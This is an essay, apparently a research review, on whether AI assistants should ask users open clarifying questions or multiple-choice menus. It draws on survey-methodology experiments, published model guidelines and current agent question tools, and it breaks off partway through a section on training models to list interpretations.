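Real people often have no answer ready. If they don't know which details matter, they may answer an open question with "I'm not sure" or "you decide", and the assistant learns almost nothing.

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, by Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, 12 people each built two small web pages with AI. They started one page by writing a prompt in an empty chat box, and the other by answering sets of questions with listed options and an optional text field. One participant said of the empty box, "I didn't have anything in mind", and others worried about leaving something out. Eight of the 12 preferred starting with the questions, and they typed about 24 fewer words of corrections that way.

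However, the guided version took almost 16 minutes longer on average, and four participants felt it limited their creativity. Participants rated the two pages about equally close to what they had intended. The empty box came with no question, so the study doesn't compare a menu with an open question. A question about who would visit the page would have given the participant who had nothing in mind a place to start.

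The objection is most convincing when the missing detail belongs to a field the user doesn't know. A shop owner who wants an app for customer records can't say which kind of database it should use, and a menu of database names won't help much. The assistant should choose the database itself, or ask something the owner does know, such as how many customers they have. The objection also holds for people who want a quick, ordinary result and have no strong preferences, because an open question makes them invent some.

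The case for multiple-choice questions is much weaker when the details come from the user's own life or work. One of Tix's participants wanted an email to a friend they hadn't spoken to in 20 years because of a fight. Only the participant knew what the fight was about and whether an apology was due, so no model could have listed the possibilities.

Someone new to AI can still know exactly what they want to tell an old friend, and inexperience with AI doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Occasional users in Tix's study favoured the version based on their answers more clearly than regular users did, although the groups were too small for Tix to test the difference.

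Research on interviewing witnesses gives another reason to ask open questions even when people find them hard. According to the Australian Psychological Society's *Investigative interviewing*, open questions bring out the most accurate accounts, and the people who struggle most with them are also more prone to error when asked other kinds of questions. Unlike a witness, who has a memory to report, a user may not yet know what they want, so the finding applies best to users who know their situation well but have trouble putting it into words. They may need more time, or a question about what happened rather than what they want.

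## The case for combining the two formats

An assistant might do better to combine open questions and menus, using one format to make up for the faults of the other. As critics of each format point out, people may not know what to say to an open question, and a menu can leave out what they mean. Saparina and Lapata, who study how language models handle ambiguous requests, also support a hybrid.

An assistant can combine the formats by adding a free-text option to a menu, following an open question with a menu, or mentioning a few examples in an open question.

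### A menu with a text box

A user asks an assistant to shorten a report. The assistant replies, "Should I cut it to one page, add a summary at the top, remove the appendices, or do something else?" The user picks the last option and types, "Merge chapters 3 and 4. They tell the same story twice."

The reasoning is that most users will find what they want on the menu and answer with a click, while the others can type what they mean in the text box. The box adds almost no effort for the first group. It also helps users who nearly agree with an option. Someone can type "one page, but keep the cost table". With only a menu, they would have to choose the one-page version and complain about the missing table later. The man in Taylor's library interviews got his wrapped terminals in roughly the same way, by correcting a librarian's wrong guesses.

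There is little direct evidence for the text box. Agarwal and colleagues tested guided questions that included one, but nobody in the study saw the same questions without it.

The user also reads the menu before typing anything, so the options can influence the answer. Suppose the last reader found the report evasive. A user who sees three ways of cutting the report may think "something else" means another way of cutting it, and so not mention the evasiveness, even though the text box allows any answer.

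### An open question, then a menu

Suppose the assistant first asks, "What should the shorter version look like?" The user answers, "Just the main points." That could mean two things, so the assistant asks, "Do you want a single page with only the main points, or the full report with the main points at the top?" The user picks the single page.

Here the user speaks before the assistant has suggested anything, so the assistant can base its options on what they said. The menu then only has to cover what the first answer left unclear. If the user had explained that the finance director only wants to know whether the project is over budget, the assistant could have skipped the menu and started work.

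Interviewers call this order a funnel. They begin with a broad question, such as what someone thinks of the local hospital, and move on to specific ones, such as how long that person waited on their last visit. A reverse funnel begins with the waiting time and ends with the general opinion.

The usual advice is to use the funnel with people who know the subject and are willing to talk about it. The interviewer hears what matters to them before a specific question can influence their answer. The reverse order suits people who have given the subject little thought or don't much want to discuss it. A few easy questions remind them of what happened, which gives them something to base an opinion on. But that opinion may depend too heavily on whatever the interviewer asked about first.

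Two users might ask an assistant to shorten a report. One has watched colleagues lose interest halfway through it and has plenty to say, which an open question will bring out. The other may only know that their manager wants a shorter version by Friday. The assistant could first ask that user, "Is there a page limit?" and "Do the readers already know the project?", and then, "Is there anything else the short version has to do?" By the time the user gets to the open question, they have thought about the readers, perhaps for the first time.

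An interviewer may have an hour, though, while an assistant can probably ask only two or three questions before the user loses patience. A funnel also works only if the assistant writes the second question after reading the first answer. An assistant that sends several questions together as a form can choose their order, but it can't base the later questions on the earlier answers.

### An open question with examples

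The assistant can also put its suggestions inside an open question: "How should I shorten it? You might want, for example, a one-page version or a summary at the top." The user replies, "One page, but the risk table has to stay, because the auditors asked for it."

The examples show what kind of answer is useful. Without them, a user asked "What should the shorter version look like?" might reasonably talk about fonts. The examples also give a user with nothing in mind a place to start, as multiple-choice options do, but without implying that the list is complete. That matters because models often leave out valid options, as they did in the IBM experiment.

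People may still pick one of the examples as if they were the only options. I expect this to be less of a problem without buttons, because the user has to type either way, and adding "but the risk table has to stay" takes only a few more words.

The choice of examples matters too. A one-page version and a summary at the top are both fixes for a report that is too long. If the second example were "the same report without the jargon", the user could see that other kinds of answer are welcome. The assistant could also follow the librarians' advice and ask about the situation: "Who is it for? The board, for example, or a colleague who is new to the project?"

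### Asking or stating an assumption

All three combinations interrupt the user. An assistant that isn't sure what someone wants can instead state an assumption and carry on: "I've cut it to one page, assuming the board will read it. Tell me if you wanted something else." This works like a yes/no question, with the assistant taking silence as a yes.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has included both approaches for some time. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a guideline from an earlier version: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." Guidelines are weak defaults that users and developers can shift without an explicit instruction, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). According to the same post, models working as agents should fill in missing details themselves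 while controlling side effects.

A wrong assumption can do damage in that kind of work. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI said models should identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask "as appropriate".

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first among five values. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a model should state its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is costly. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user first if the bank details have changed.

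Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes handling an ambiguous request by covering all the readings if possible. For the report, the assistant could produce both a one-page version and a full version with a summary, since writing the second takes very little time, but it can't carry out every reading of a payment request. Mowshowitz also quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. If the assistant states its assumption and the user reads it, the decision is no longer private.

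Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, gives similar guidance. It tells Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to ask a question and keep working, or to make its choices clear and reversible. It should take special care before destructive actions, when pausing is most likely to be worth the delay.

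This guidance is about when to ask. Cornelißen and Mowshowitz mention no advice in the new Spec about whether a question should list options, and the constitution has none either. In practice, the format depends largely on the tools models use to ask.

### How current products ask

A tool here is a function that a model can call while it works. Its description specifies when the model should use it, and its required fields limit the questions the model can write.

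Claude's tool is called AskUserQuestion. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers building on Claude, explains that Claude calls it when a task has "multiple valid approaches". Each call contains one to four questions with two to four options each, and Claude can let the user select more than one option. Every option has a label and a description. Developers can also have Claude add a small mock-up to an option when a visual comparison helps, such as for layouts. This should help people who would struggle to describe a design in words.

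These developers have to add the text box themselves. Anthropic advises them to include an "Other" choice, because Claude's options "won't always cover what users want", and to pass on whatever the user types. In the sample program, a user can type "i don't know" instead of picking a number. In a newer version of Anthropic's guide, an application can also accept a general reply that doesn't answer any of the questions, so users can object to the questions themselves.

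OpenClaw's *Ask user* describes a similar tool, ask_user, for an agent that people can use through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram. The tool allows one to three questions with two to four options each, and automatically adds a free-text option. The agent must list its recommended option first and mark it "(Recommended)", although the position and label may both influence the user's choice. It should ask only about decisions that "genuinely belong to the user", and normally one question at a time, which lets it base the next question on the answer.

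Claude's tool can wait indefinitely for an answer, while OpenClaw's times out after 15 minutes by default and the agent continues with its best judgment. Since the agent has already marked a recommended option, it will presumably go with that one, so an unanswered menu works much like a stated assumption.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers a tool for asking multiple-choice, multiple-selection and plain-text questions. The first two types always include an "Other" option. According to the tool's description, models should use it for ambiguous requirements, choices between valid approaches, information only the user has, and confirming a plan, but not for simple yes/no confirmations or trivial decisions. OpenClaw's agents, by contrast, shouldn't ask users to confirm a plan.

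The command-line version of Google's Antigravity has a tool called ask_question. *115/15*, a tutorial in Chinese (AndyAWD, 2026), explains that the tool needs at least two options and always adds a "Write-in" entry. One example asks the user to choose or enter a name for a new folder, and offers "src", "app" and "lib". A folder can have almost any name, so this is an open question with examples presented as options.

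| Tool | Options per question | Free-text option | Question without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's AskUserQuestion | 2 to 4 | The application has to add it | No |
| OpenClaw's ask_user | 2 to 4 | Automatic | No |
| LangChain's tool | No limit given | Automatic | Yes |
| Antigravity's ask_question | At least 2 | Automatic | No |

With three of the four tools, a model can ask a purely open question only in ordinary chat. AndyAWD recommends doing this when there are no options to suggest. OpenClaw's agents also ask in plain text on WhatsApp, Signal and other apps that can't display its question panel.

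This inconvenience could affect which questions models ask. When Claude calls AskUserQuestion, its work pauses and resumes with the answer, whereas asking in chat ends its turn until the user's next message. A model in the middle of a long task therefore has a practical reason to use the tool and make up options, even when it has no good ones. Anthropic notes that developers can build their own tools for other kinds of input, and one that asks a plain text question, like LangChain's, would remove the problem.

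Google has also been testing menus in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In September 2026, *Google AI Mode More Query Expansion Options* (Schwartz, 2026) reported follow-up questions that let people select several answers. In November, *Google AI Mode Follow-Up Questionnaire Style* (Schwartz, 2026) reported a newer version resembling a multiple-choice questionnaire. Both reports rely on sightings by people who follow Google's search results. Neither gives figures on how users respond, so the reports show that Google is interested in the format but not that it works.

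### Does anyone use the text box?

A sceptic might argue that adding a free-text option to a multiple-choice question makes little difference in practice, because hardly anyone will use it. Survey respondents seldom choose "Other", even when the list lacks their answer, and clicking is easier than writing a sentence.

Low use doesn't prove this, because most people don't need the box. Suppose 100 people see a menu and four of them type an answer. If the menu lacked the right option for only five people, the box helped nearly everyone who needed it. If it lacked the right option for 30, then 26 people picked something they didn't mean or gave up. The figure to look at is the share of people with a missing answer who type it:

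rescue rate = people who type a missing answer ÷ people whose answer is missing

The figure is 80% in the first case and 13% in the second, although people use the box equally often in both. Researchers can't calculate it without knowing what people wanted before they saw the menu, and a product's click records don't show that. The second case is plausible, given how many valid options models leave out.

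The design of the box probably also makes a difference. In Antigravity, the user has to move to the last entry in the list, select it and then type. OpenClaw lets people ignore the panel and reply in the usual message box, and often accepts that reply as the answer. A label such as "None of these? Tell me what's wrong with the report" could also give people more reason to type than "Other" does.

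The sceptic is right about menus that start from the wrong question, because users may not notice that anything is missing. A library visitor who asks for the law books and is asked "Criminal, civil or something else?" will probably still say "civil" and never mention the landlord.

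## Whether listed options change what people say they want

In a split-sample experiment, survey researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, ask each group a different version of a question, and compare the answers. Because the groups differ only by chance, a large difference in answers must come from the question's form. These experiments have repeatedly found that listing answer options changes what people call important, sometimes by tens of percentage points.

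A list of options can change what people say they want in two ways, and the same list often does both. It can draw people towards an answer they wouldn't have given unprompted (steering), and it can leave out answers they would otherwise have given (narrowing).

### Jobs, national problems and an election

*The Open and Closed Question* (Schuman and Presser, 1979) describes an experiment in which one group of Americans heard "What would you most prefer in a job?" and answered in their own words, while another group picked from five answers on a card. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) gives the percentages.

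| Answer on the card | Picked it from the card | Gave a comparable open answer |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Anything else | 1% | Nearly 60% |

The common open answers missing from the card were satisfaction with the job (17.0%), pleasant work (15.4%) and working conditions (14.9%). People who would have given these answers had to choose something on the card, and many probably chose accomplishment. Some of them may only have been putting the same answer in different words. If "satisfaction" and "pleasant work" count as loose descriptions of stimulating work, the open figure rises from 21.3% to 53.7%, close to the card's 59.1%. Different wording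 doesn't explain the result for advancement, which almost ten times as many people chose when it was on the card.

To check whether the card was a bad list, Schuman and Presser wrote a new one from the open answers and ran the experiment twice more. The new categories still covered only 58% of what people said unprompted, and the open and closed forms still gave different percentages for the answers they shared. In another of their experiments, about what best prepares children for life, 61.5% chose "to think for themselves" from a list, while 4.6% said it unprompted.

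In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Schuman and Scott asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. One group answered an open question. The other group got a list of four problems, deliberately chosen because people rarely named them: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution. This group was also told they could name a different problem if they preferred. Only about 2% of the open group mentioned any of the four, but 60% of the list group picked one. Public schools were named by 1% of the open group and 32% of the list group.

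After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 58% picked the economy from a list of five issues, while 35% named it unprompted. The economy came first both ways, but the list exaggerated its lead. The list also made energy policy seem more important than it was. According to Pew Research Center's *Increase in Early Voting*, 6% picked energy from the list, while fewer than half of one percent named it unprompted.

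Compared with the open question, the list raised the economy's share more among John McCain's voters (from 18% to 46%) than among Barack Obama's (from 50% to 68%). This narrowed the gap between the two camps from 32 points to 22, making them look more alike. In the open version, 8% of McCain voters named taxes or redistribution, which weren't on the list, and fewer named Iraq or health care. An assistant that offers everyone the same few options could hide differences between its users in the same way.

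### How often people answer outside the list

These experiments also give a rough estimate of how often people use "Other" when their answer isn't listed. The share of the open group who give an unlisted answer approximates the share of the list group who would have given one. The rescue rate is the fraction of those people in the list group who supply their answer anyway.

| Question | Off-list answers, open version | Off-list answers, list version | Estimated rescue rate |
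|---|---|---|---|
| What people want in a job | Nearly 60% | 1% | 2% |
| Main issue in the 2008 election | 43% | 8% | 19% |
| Most important national problem | About 93% | About 39% | 42% |

The job question asked people to choose from the card and didn't suggest going beyond it. In Pew's survey, voters could volunteer another issue. Schuman and Scott invited people to name a different problem, and got the highest rate of answers outside the list. This fits the idea that a clear invitation helps, but their list was also so odd that many people must have noticed something was missing. None of the three experiments varied the invitation while keeping the list the same.

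Even the highest of these rates is below half. The estimates assume that people would want to give the same answer with the list in front of them as they gave unprompted. That assumption is disputable, because a list can remind people of something they care about more.

### Reminders

Schuman and Scott also asked about the most important national or world events or changes of the previous 50 years. About 1% of the open group named the invention of the computer, but about 30% chose it when it was on a list. Most of the people who chose it probably already thought computers mattered, but an open question would have made them think of wars and assassinations, because an invention doesn't easily come to mind as an "event". For these people, the listed option may have produced the better answer.

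Survey researchers use reminders to help people recall the past, a method called aided recall. For example, they show people a list of newspapers and ask which ones they read yesterday. Such lists increase the amount of activity people report, but Kalton and Schuman note that part of the increase may be false, because people also count things they did before the period in question.

When an assistant lists options, users are more likely to think of those than of unlisted ones they might prefer. A user with a long report might see "add a summary at the top" and realise that a summary would suit the board. If the menu doesn't mention removing jargon, the same user may not think of it, even if they would have preferred it.

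### Hints about what the asker expects

People also use the options to work out what kind of answer is normal. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues showed this in *Response Scales* (1985) by asking Germans how much television they watched each day. One group's scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other's from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". In the first group, 16% reported watching for more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% in the second. Both scales covered every possible answer, so narrowing can't have caused the difference.

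Few people know exactly how much television they watch. The researchers suggest that respondents assume the scale reflects ordinary viewing habits, with the average around the middle, and use it to estimate their own. The scale also affected how people saw themselves. Those given the low scale had answers near the top of it, and they later rated television as a bigger part of their leisure time.

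The same could happen with a list of lengths. Suppose the report has 40 pages. A user who has no particular length in mind sees "one page, two pages or three pages" and picks two. If the assistant had offered 10, 15 or 20 pages, the user might have picked 15, and either choice would have felt sensible and moderate to them.

The wording of an option also affects how many people choose it. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked half of a sample of Americans whether President Bush should put domestic or foreign policy first, and 34% chose foreign policy. The other half were offered "the war on terrorism" instead of "foreign policy", and 52% chose it, although fighting terrorism is only one part of foreign policy. A vivid, specific option can attract more people than a broader one that includes it. An assistant that describes one option in detail and the others in two words each may therefore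 bias the choice unintentionally.

Listed options can also influence the answer to an open question that comes after them. Pew Research Center usually asks its open questions near the start of a survey, because people who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to repeat ideas from those questions. This supports having an assistant ask its open question before it lists options.

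### Satisficing, order and the pull of "yes"

Working out the best answer takes effort, and people sometimes stop at the first one that will do. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, and Krosnick applied the idea to surveys in *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991). According to Krosnick, people satisfice more when a question is hard, when they find this kind of thinking difficult, and when they don't much care about the answer.

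If people satisfice, the order of the options should matter. Someone reading a list from the top may stop at the first acceptable option. Someone listening to a list can't consider each option properly before the next one arrives, so they remember the last few best. Krosnick and Alwin tested the prediction for written lists in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (1987), using a card with 13 qualities a child might have. People were more likely to choose a quality when it came near the top, and the effect was stronger among respondents with less education and a smaller vocabulary. Pew Research Center also says that people tend to favour early options on paper or screen and late ones on the telephone.

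The order of the options usually has only a modest effect, though. In experiments with four simple questions that interviewers read aloud, Kalton and colleagues found a shift of around 2% towards the first option, which isn't what the theory predicts for spoken lists. Swapping two neighbouring answers in Bing's panes also had a small effect. Which options are listed seems to matter much more than their order.

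Pew shuffles many of its lists so that no option is always first. Across thousands of respondents, this evens out the errors caused by option order, so the poll's totals are about right. Shuffling helps an assistant's user much less, because that user sees only one order and gets one result.

Yes/no questions also bias answers, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, and 59.6% agreed. They asked another group whether social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and 43.2% disagreed. Both answers express the same opinion, so the percentages should have matched. If users behave similarly, some who would have chosen a longer version if the assistant had mentioned one will say yes to "Should I cut it to one page?" Pew recommends offering a choice between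 two statements instead.

### Defaults and recommendations

A default is what happens if the person does nothing. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79% of them agreed. Compared with having to choose, the opt-in default lowered agreement by 37 percentage points, while the opt-out default made little difference.

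People stick with a default partly because changing it takes effort. They may also read it as advice. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006), McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein found that people inferred from a default what the policy's designers thought others should do.

Some current agents mark an option in their questions as "recommended", which isn't quite the same as making it the default. The user still has to click, and choosing another option takes no more effort. The label only makes explicit the advice that a default implies. Evidence about defaults therefore can't show how strong the label's effect is.

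Following the advice is often reasonable. A shop owner who can't tell one database from another should probably accept the agent's suggestion. The "(Recommended)" label is harder to defend when the answer depends on something only the user knows. An assistant that doesn't know auditors asked for the risk table has no basis for recommending its removal, but the label looks the same as it does on the database suggestion.

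### Questions about prices

Economists have had a version of this dispute since they began asking people what they would pay to protect things with no market price, such as a coastline or a species. Researchers can ask an open question about the most a person would pay, or a take-it-or-leave-it question about whether the person would pay a set price, such as $50. In the second format, they give different people different prices and use the share who say yes at each price to estimate what the public would pay.

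The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill made these estimates important in court. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether the estimates were reliable enough to use. One member, Howard Schuman, had shown in experiments how much a list can distort answers. In its 1993 report, the panel still preferred closed questions, worded as a vote on a proposal with a stated cost.

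The panel's first reason was that a yes/no question is more realistic. People vote on proposals and decide whether to buy things at a stated price, but they almost never have to put a price on a public good, so their figures are likely to depend on trivial details of the question. The second reason was that an open question encourages exaggeration. Someone who cares about seabirds can name a huge sum to make a point without having to pay it. With a yes/no vote at a fixed price, people have no strategic reason to answer untruthfully.

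A stated price causes a different problem, called anchoring, in which people's judgements move towards a number they have just seen. In an example from Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), visitors to a science museum in San Francisco said how much they would pay each year to save 50,000 seabirds from small oil spills. The average was $64 when the question mentioned no figure, $20 when it first mentioned $5, and $143 when it first mentioned $400.

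Starting figures can even affect answers about facts. Kalton and Schuman describe a telephone survey by Locander and Burton that asked for family income through a series of yes/no questions. One version first asked whether it was more than $5,000 and worked upwards until the person said no. Another started at $25,000 and worked down until the person said yes. The share of families reporting incomes of $15,000 or more was 37.5% in the first version and 63.7% in the second. Anchoring may not explain all of the difference, since one careless answer could end the series early, which meant a low income in the first version and a high income in the second.

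The panel's point about realism applies fairly well to assistants, because most people find it easier to accept or reject a described version than to write a specification. The point about exaggeration doesn't apply, because users gain nothing by misleading an assistant that is working for them. Anchoring should be a concern whenever the options contain numbers, such as a length, a budget or a deadline. The panel also wanted its yes/no vote to include an explicit no-answer option and to be followed by an open question asking people why they voted as they did. Both would be easy to add to an assistant's menu.

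### Preferences that form during the question

Anyone who says that listed options distort an answer assumes that the person answering already had one. *Asking Questions* (2023), a chapter on measurement in the social sciences, describes this as a basic premise of survey research. It quotes Martin's 1984 summary that respondents "can give valid reports of their own subjective states".

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced some of the best-known evidence against this premise. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973), they report an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers considered pairs of bets like this one:

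| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Bet B | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

The gamblers first chose between the two bets, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. About half chose the safer Bet A, but 87% of those gamblers then put a higher price on Bet B. A common explanation is that people choosing between bets pay most attention to the chance of winning, while people naming a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust enough for how unlikely it is.

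Choosing between two bets resembles answering a multiple-choice question, and naming a price resembles answering an open one. The gamblers' two answers contradict each other, and nothing in the experiment establishes either one as the true preference. *The Construction of Preference* (2006), edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, collects decades of similar research. Its central idea is that people often work out a preference when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind, rather than recalling one from memory.

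When researchers ask the same people the same political question a few months apart, typically only about half give the same answer both times. In experiments by Schuman and Presser, about 30% of respondents gave an opinion on proposed laws that hardly any of them can have heard of. That fell to 10% or less when "no opinion" was one of the choices. If an assistant's multiple-choice question has no equivalent option, such as "no preference, you decide", some of the answers will probably mean very little.

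*Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that AI agents should help people construct preferences instead of only asking for them. In its human study, people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered ten questions, such as which neckline they preferred. They could type an answer, ask for examples, ask for an explanation or say that they didn't care. People saw options only if they asked for examples, so the agent could find out whether someone already had a preference, such as a V-neck, before suggesting any.

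When people construct a preference while answering, it is harder to say that a menu distorts it, but whoever writes the menu has more influence over the result. A user who has never thought about the report's readers will form a preference from the three options on the screen, and could have formed a different one from three others. But people don't construct every preference this way. In the job experiment, pay and job security got almost the same percentages in both forms of the question, which suggests that people with a definite, concrete wish mostly stated it however the interviewer asked. A user whose finance director needs the budget status before two o'clock already knows what the report must include, and a menu that leaves it out narrows their answer.

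### Open questions mislead too

Defenders of listed options can reply that open answers are no more accurate a guide to what people want, because people leave out whatever they take for granted. Someone in a very secure job may not mention security when asked what they want from work, but resign as soon as it's threatened. Someone asked how a shorter version of a report should look won't think to say that the figures must still add up.

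People also leave out what they can't bring to mind, and small changes to an open question affect how much they remember. In experiments by Cannell and colleagues, one group heard "What health problems have you had in the past year?" The other group heard the same question after two sentences that added no information, and reported more health problems. The researchers suggest that the extra seconds gave people time to think, and that the longer question seemed more important.

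The wording of an open question can influence answers as strongly as a list of options. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, started with the traditional survey question about the most important problem facing the country today and changed it one part at a time, keeping every version open.

| What the question asked for | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
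|---|---|---|
| The country's most important problem today | 49% | 1% |
| The world's most important problem today | 32% | 7% |
| The world's most important problem in the future | 21% | 14% |
| The world's most serious future problem if nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% |

Anyone who relied on the first version would have concluded that Americans hardly cared about the environment. These are different questions, and people can answer each one differently without contradicting themselves. But all four are meant to find out what worries people, and whoever writes the question decides which worries come up. "What should the shorter version look like?" similarly directs a user towards appearance and length, even though it lists no options.

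Schuman and Presser reached a similar view of their own experiments. Effortmark's *Book review* quotes their warning that "inadvertent phrasing of the open question itself can constrain responses", and their admission that the results don't strongly support the superiority of open questions. They recommended trying both forms when developing a question. Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes classifies people more accurately. "Satisfaction", for instance, could refer to almost any aspect of a job, and a list makes the person specify which one. In support of open questions, Geer's experiment in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (1991) found that open answers do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns.

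Schuman and Scott decided that neither form could be trusted to measure preferences in an absolute sense. In a passage quoted by Mystery Pollster, a blog about polling, they recommend "giving up the hope that a question, or even a set of questions" can do this, and using surveys to follow changes over time and compare social groups. That's sensible for a pollster, who can ask the same slightly biased question every year and watch the trend. But an assistant asked to shorten a report has to find out what one user wants now.

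### Options written by AI

There is little direct evidence on whether menus written by AI assistants change what people say they want, and most existing studies measure something else. *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025) compared ways of finding out what a client wants from a designer. Clients either chose answers or typed them, with or without AI. With AI, chosen answers were 0.50 points clearer and typed answers were 0.21 points clearer. These clarity scores don't show whether the options steered clients, because a client can give a clear answer by picking a well-written option that doesn't quite match what they had in mind.

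Some of these clients sound easy to steer. One with little design experience worried that "maybe my ideas don't make sense at all." Someone that unsure will probably defer to a list of professional-sounding options.

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues compared conversations with and without clarifying questions, so it can't separate the effect of listing options from the effect of asking a question. The closest evidence comes from writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggested phrases favoured one side. These people argued for that side more often, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had also shifted towards it. Suggestions from a language model can evidently change what people say, even when they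 are free to ignore them. The experiment doesn't show whether a neutral menu of ways to shorten a report would have a similar effect, because its model was deliberately set up to favour one side.

### From surveys to a user's own task

Listed options probably influence answers less with assistants than in surveys. Survey respondents gain nothing by answering carefully, but a careless answer to an assistant can give the user a worse result. The user also sees that result within minutes and can object to it. The survey questions that produced the biggest effects asked people to name the most important of many things they cared about. Several answers were nearly tied, so a small influence could decide between them. Most clarifying questions are narrower. A user who means fiscal quarters won't pick calendar quarters just because they were listed first.

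Other differences suggest that an assistant's options influence people more than a survey's do. A question in the middle of a task interrupts people, and people in a hurry settle for an answer that is good enough. The assistant has read the report and may seem to know more about it than a pollster knows about a respondent's job, which gives its options more authority. It also writes its options for this one request, so a missing option is harder to notice than on a generic list.

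Split-sample surveys could understate how often a list of options changes people's answers, because they only compare group totals. If a list moves ten people from pay to security and ten others from security to pay, the percentages stay the same. This matters for an assistant because each user gets their own result.

Listed options probably have only a slight effect on what users say they want when a request has a few possible readings and the user meant one of them, but a substantial effect when the request is underspecified and the question is about something the user hasn't thought about.

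An experiment could test whether listed options change what people say they want. Each participant would bring a long report of their own that a real reader needs in a shorter version. The researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups. The first group would answer an open question. The second would get a menu about length (one page, a summary at the top, no appendices), and the third would get a menu about content (less jargon, merged chapters, a blunter conclusion). Both menus would include a text box. The assistant would then write the version each person asked for, along with one version for every option on both menus. The next day, participants would see all their versions, unlabelled and in random order, and pick the one to send.

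Their choices the next day would separate the explanations. Suppose all three groups prefer the same kinds of version. If people with a menu had asked for their eventual favourite less often than people with an open question, the menus distorted an existing preference. If they had asked for it more often, the menus worked as reminders. But if people who saw the menu about length still prefer the length-based versions, and people who saw the other menu prefer the content-based ones, the menus shaped the preferences, and the effect lasted at least a day.

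The researchers could measure both effects in the same study by shuffling the options and putting "(Recommended)" on one at random. They should also include some plainly ambiguous requests, such as the one about quarters, where the menu ought to make almost no difference. They would need about 290 people in each group to detect a difference between 20% and 30% in the share of people choosing a given kind of version.

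## Whether the assistant's options include what the user means

Few survey respondents volunteer their answer when it is missing from the list. With an assistant, the harm this does depends on how often its options leave out what the user means. Survey researchers can test a list on a few hundred people before using it, but an assistant writes its options in seconds and only the user checks them.

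### Measuring a menu

Suppose "make this report shorter" had exactly four valid interpretations: cut it to one page, add a summary at the top, remove the appendices, or merge overlapping chapters. An assistant offers a one-page version, a summary at the top, and a smaller font. The smaller font isn't a valid interpretation, because the report would take just as long to read.

Two of the three options are valid, so the menu's precision is 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 67%. The menu contains two of the four valid interpretations, so its recall, or coverage, is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%.

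A menu has full coverage only if it includes every interpretation, and this one doesn't. Replacing the smaller font option with "remove the appendices" raises precision to 100% and recall to 75%, but the menu still omits the merged chapters. Over many requests, full coverage is the share of menus that have it. A model that always listed three of four interpretations would score 75% for recall and 0% for full coverage.

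These figures don't measure the share of users who find what they mean, because some interpretations are more common than others. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, give the example "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", which is more likely to refer to the American bill than to the Canadian or Australian one. If 60% of users want a one-page version and 5% want the chapters merged, a menu that omits only the merged chapters includes what 95% of users want, while one that omits only the one-page version includes what 40% want. Both menus have a recall of 75% because each includes three of the four interpretations.

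### Training a model to list every interpretation

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to respond to an ambiguous question with a list of interpretations, each with its own answer. In one test conversation, the user asks when Bohemia ruled Silesia, a region in Central Europe, and then asks, "What other state ruled it?" The answer could be Greater Moravia (before Bohemia), the early Polish state (after it) or the Holy Roman Empire (centuries later).

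They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score depended on the kind of question:

reward on an ambiguous question = correct answers found ÷ all correct answers

reward on a clear question = correct answers given ÷ all answers given

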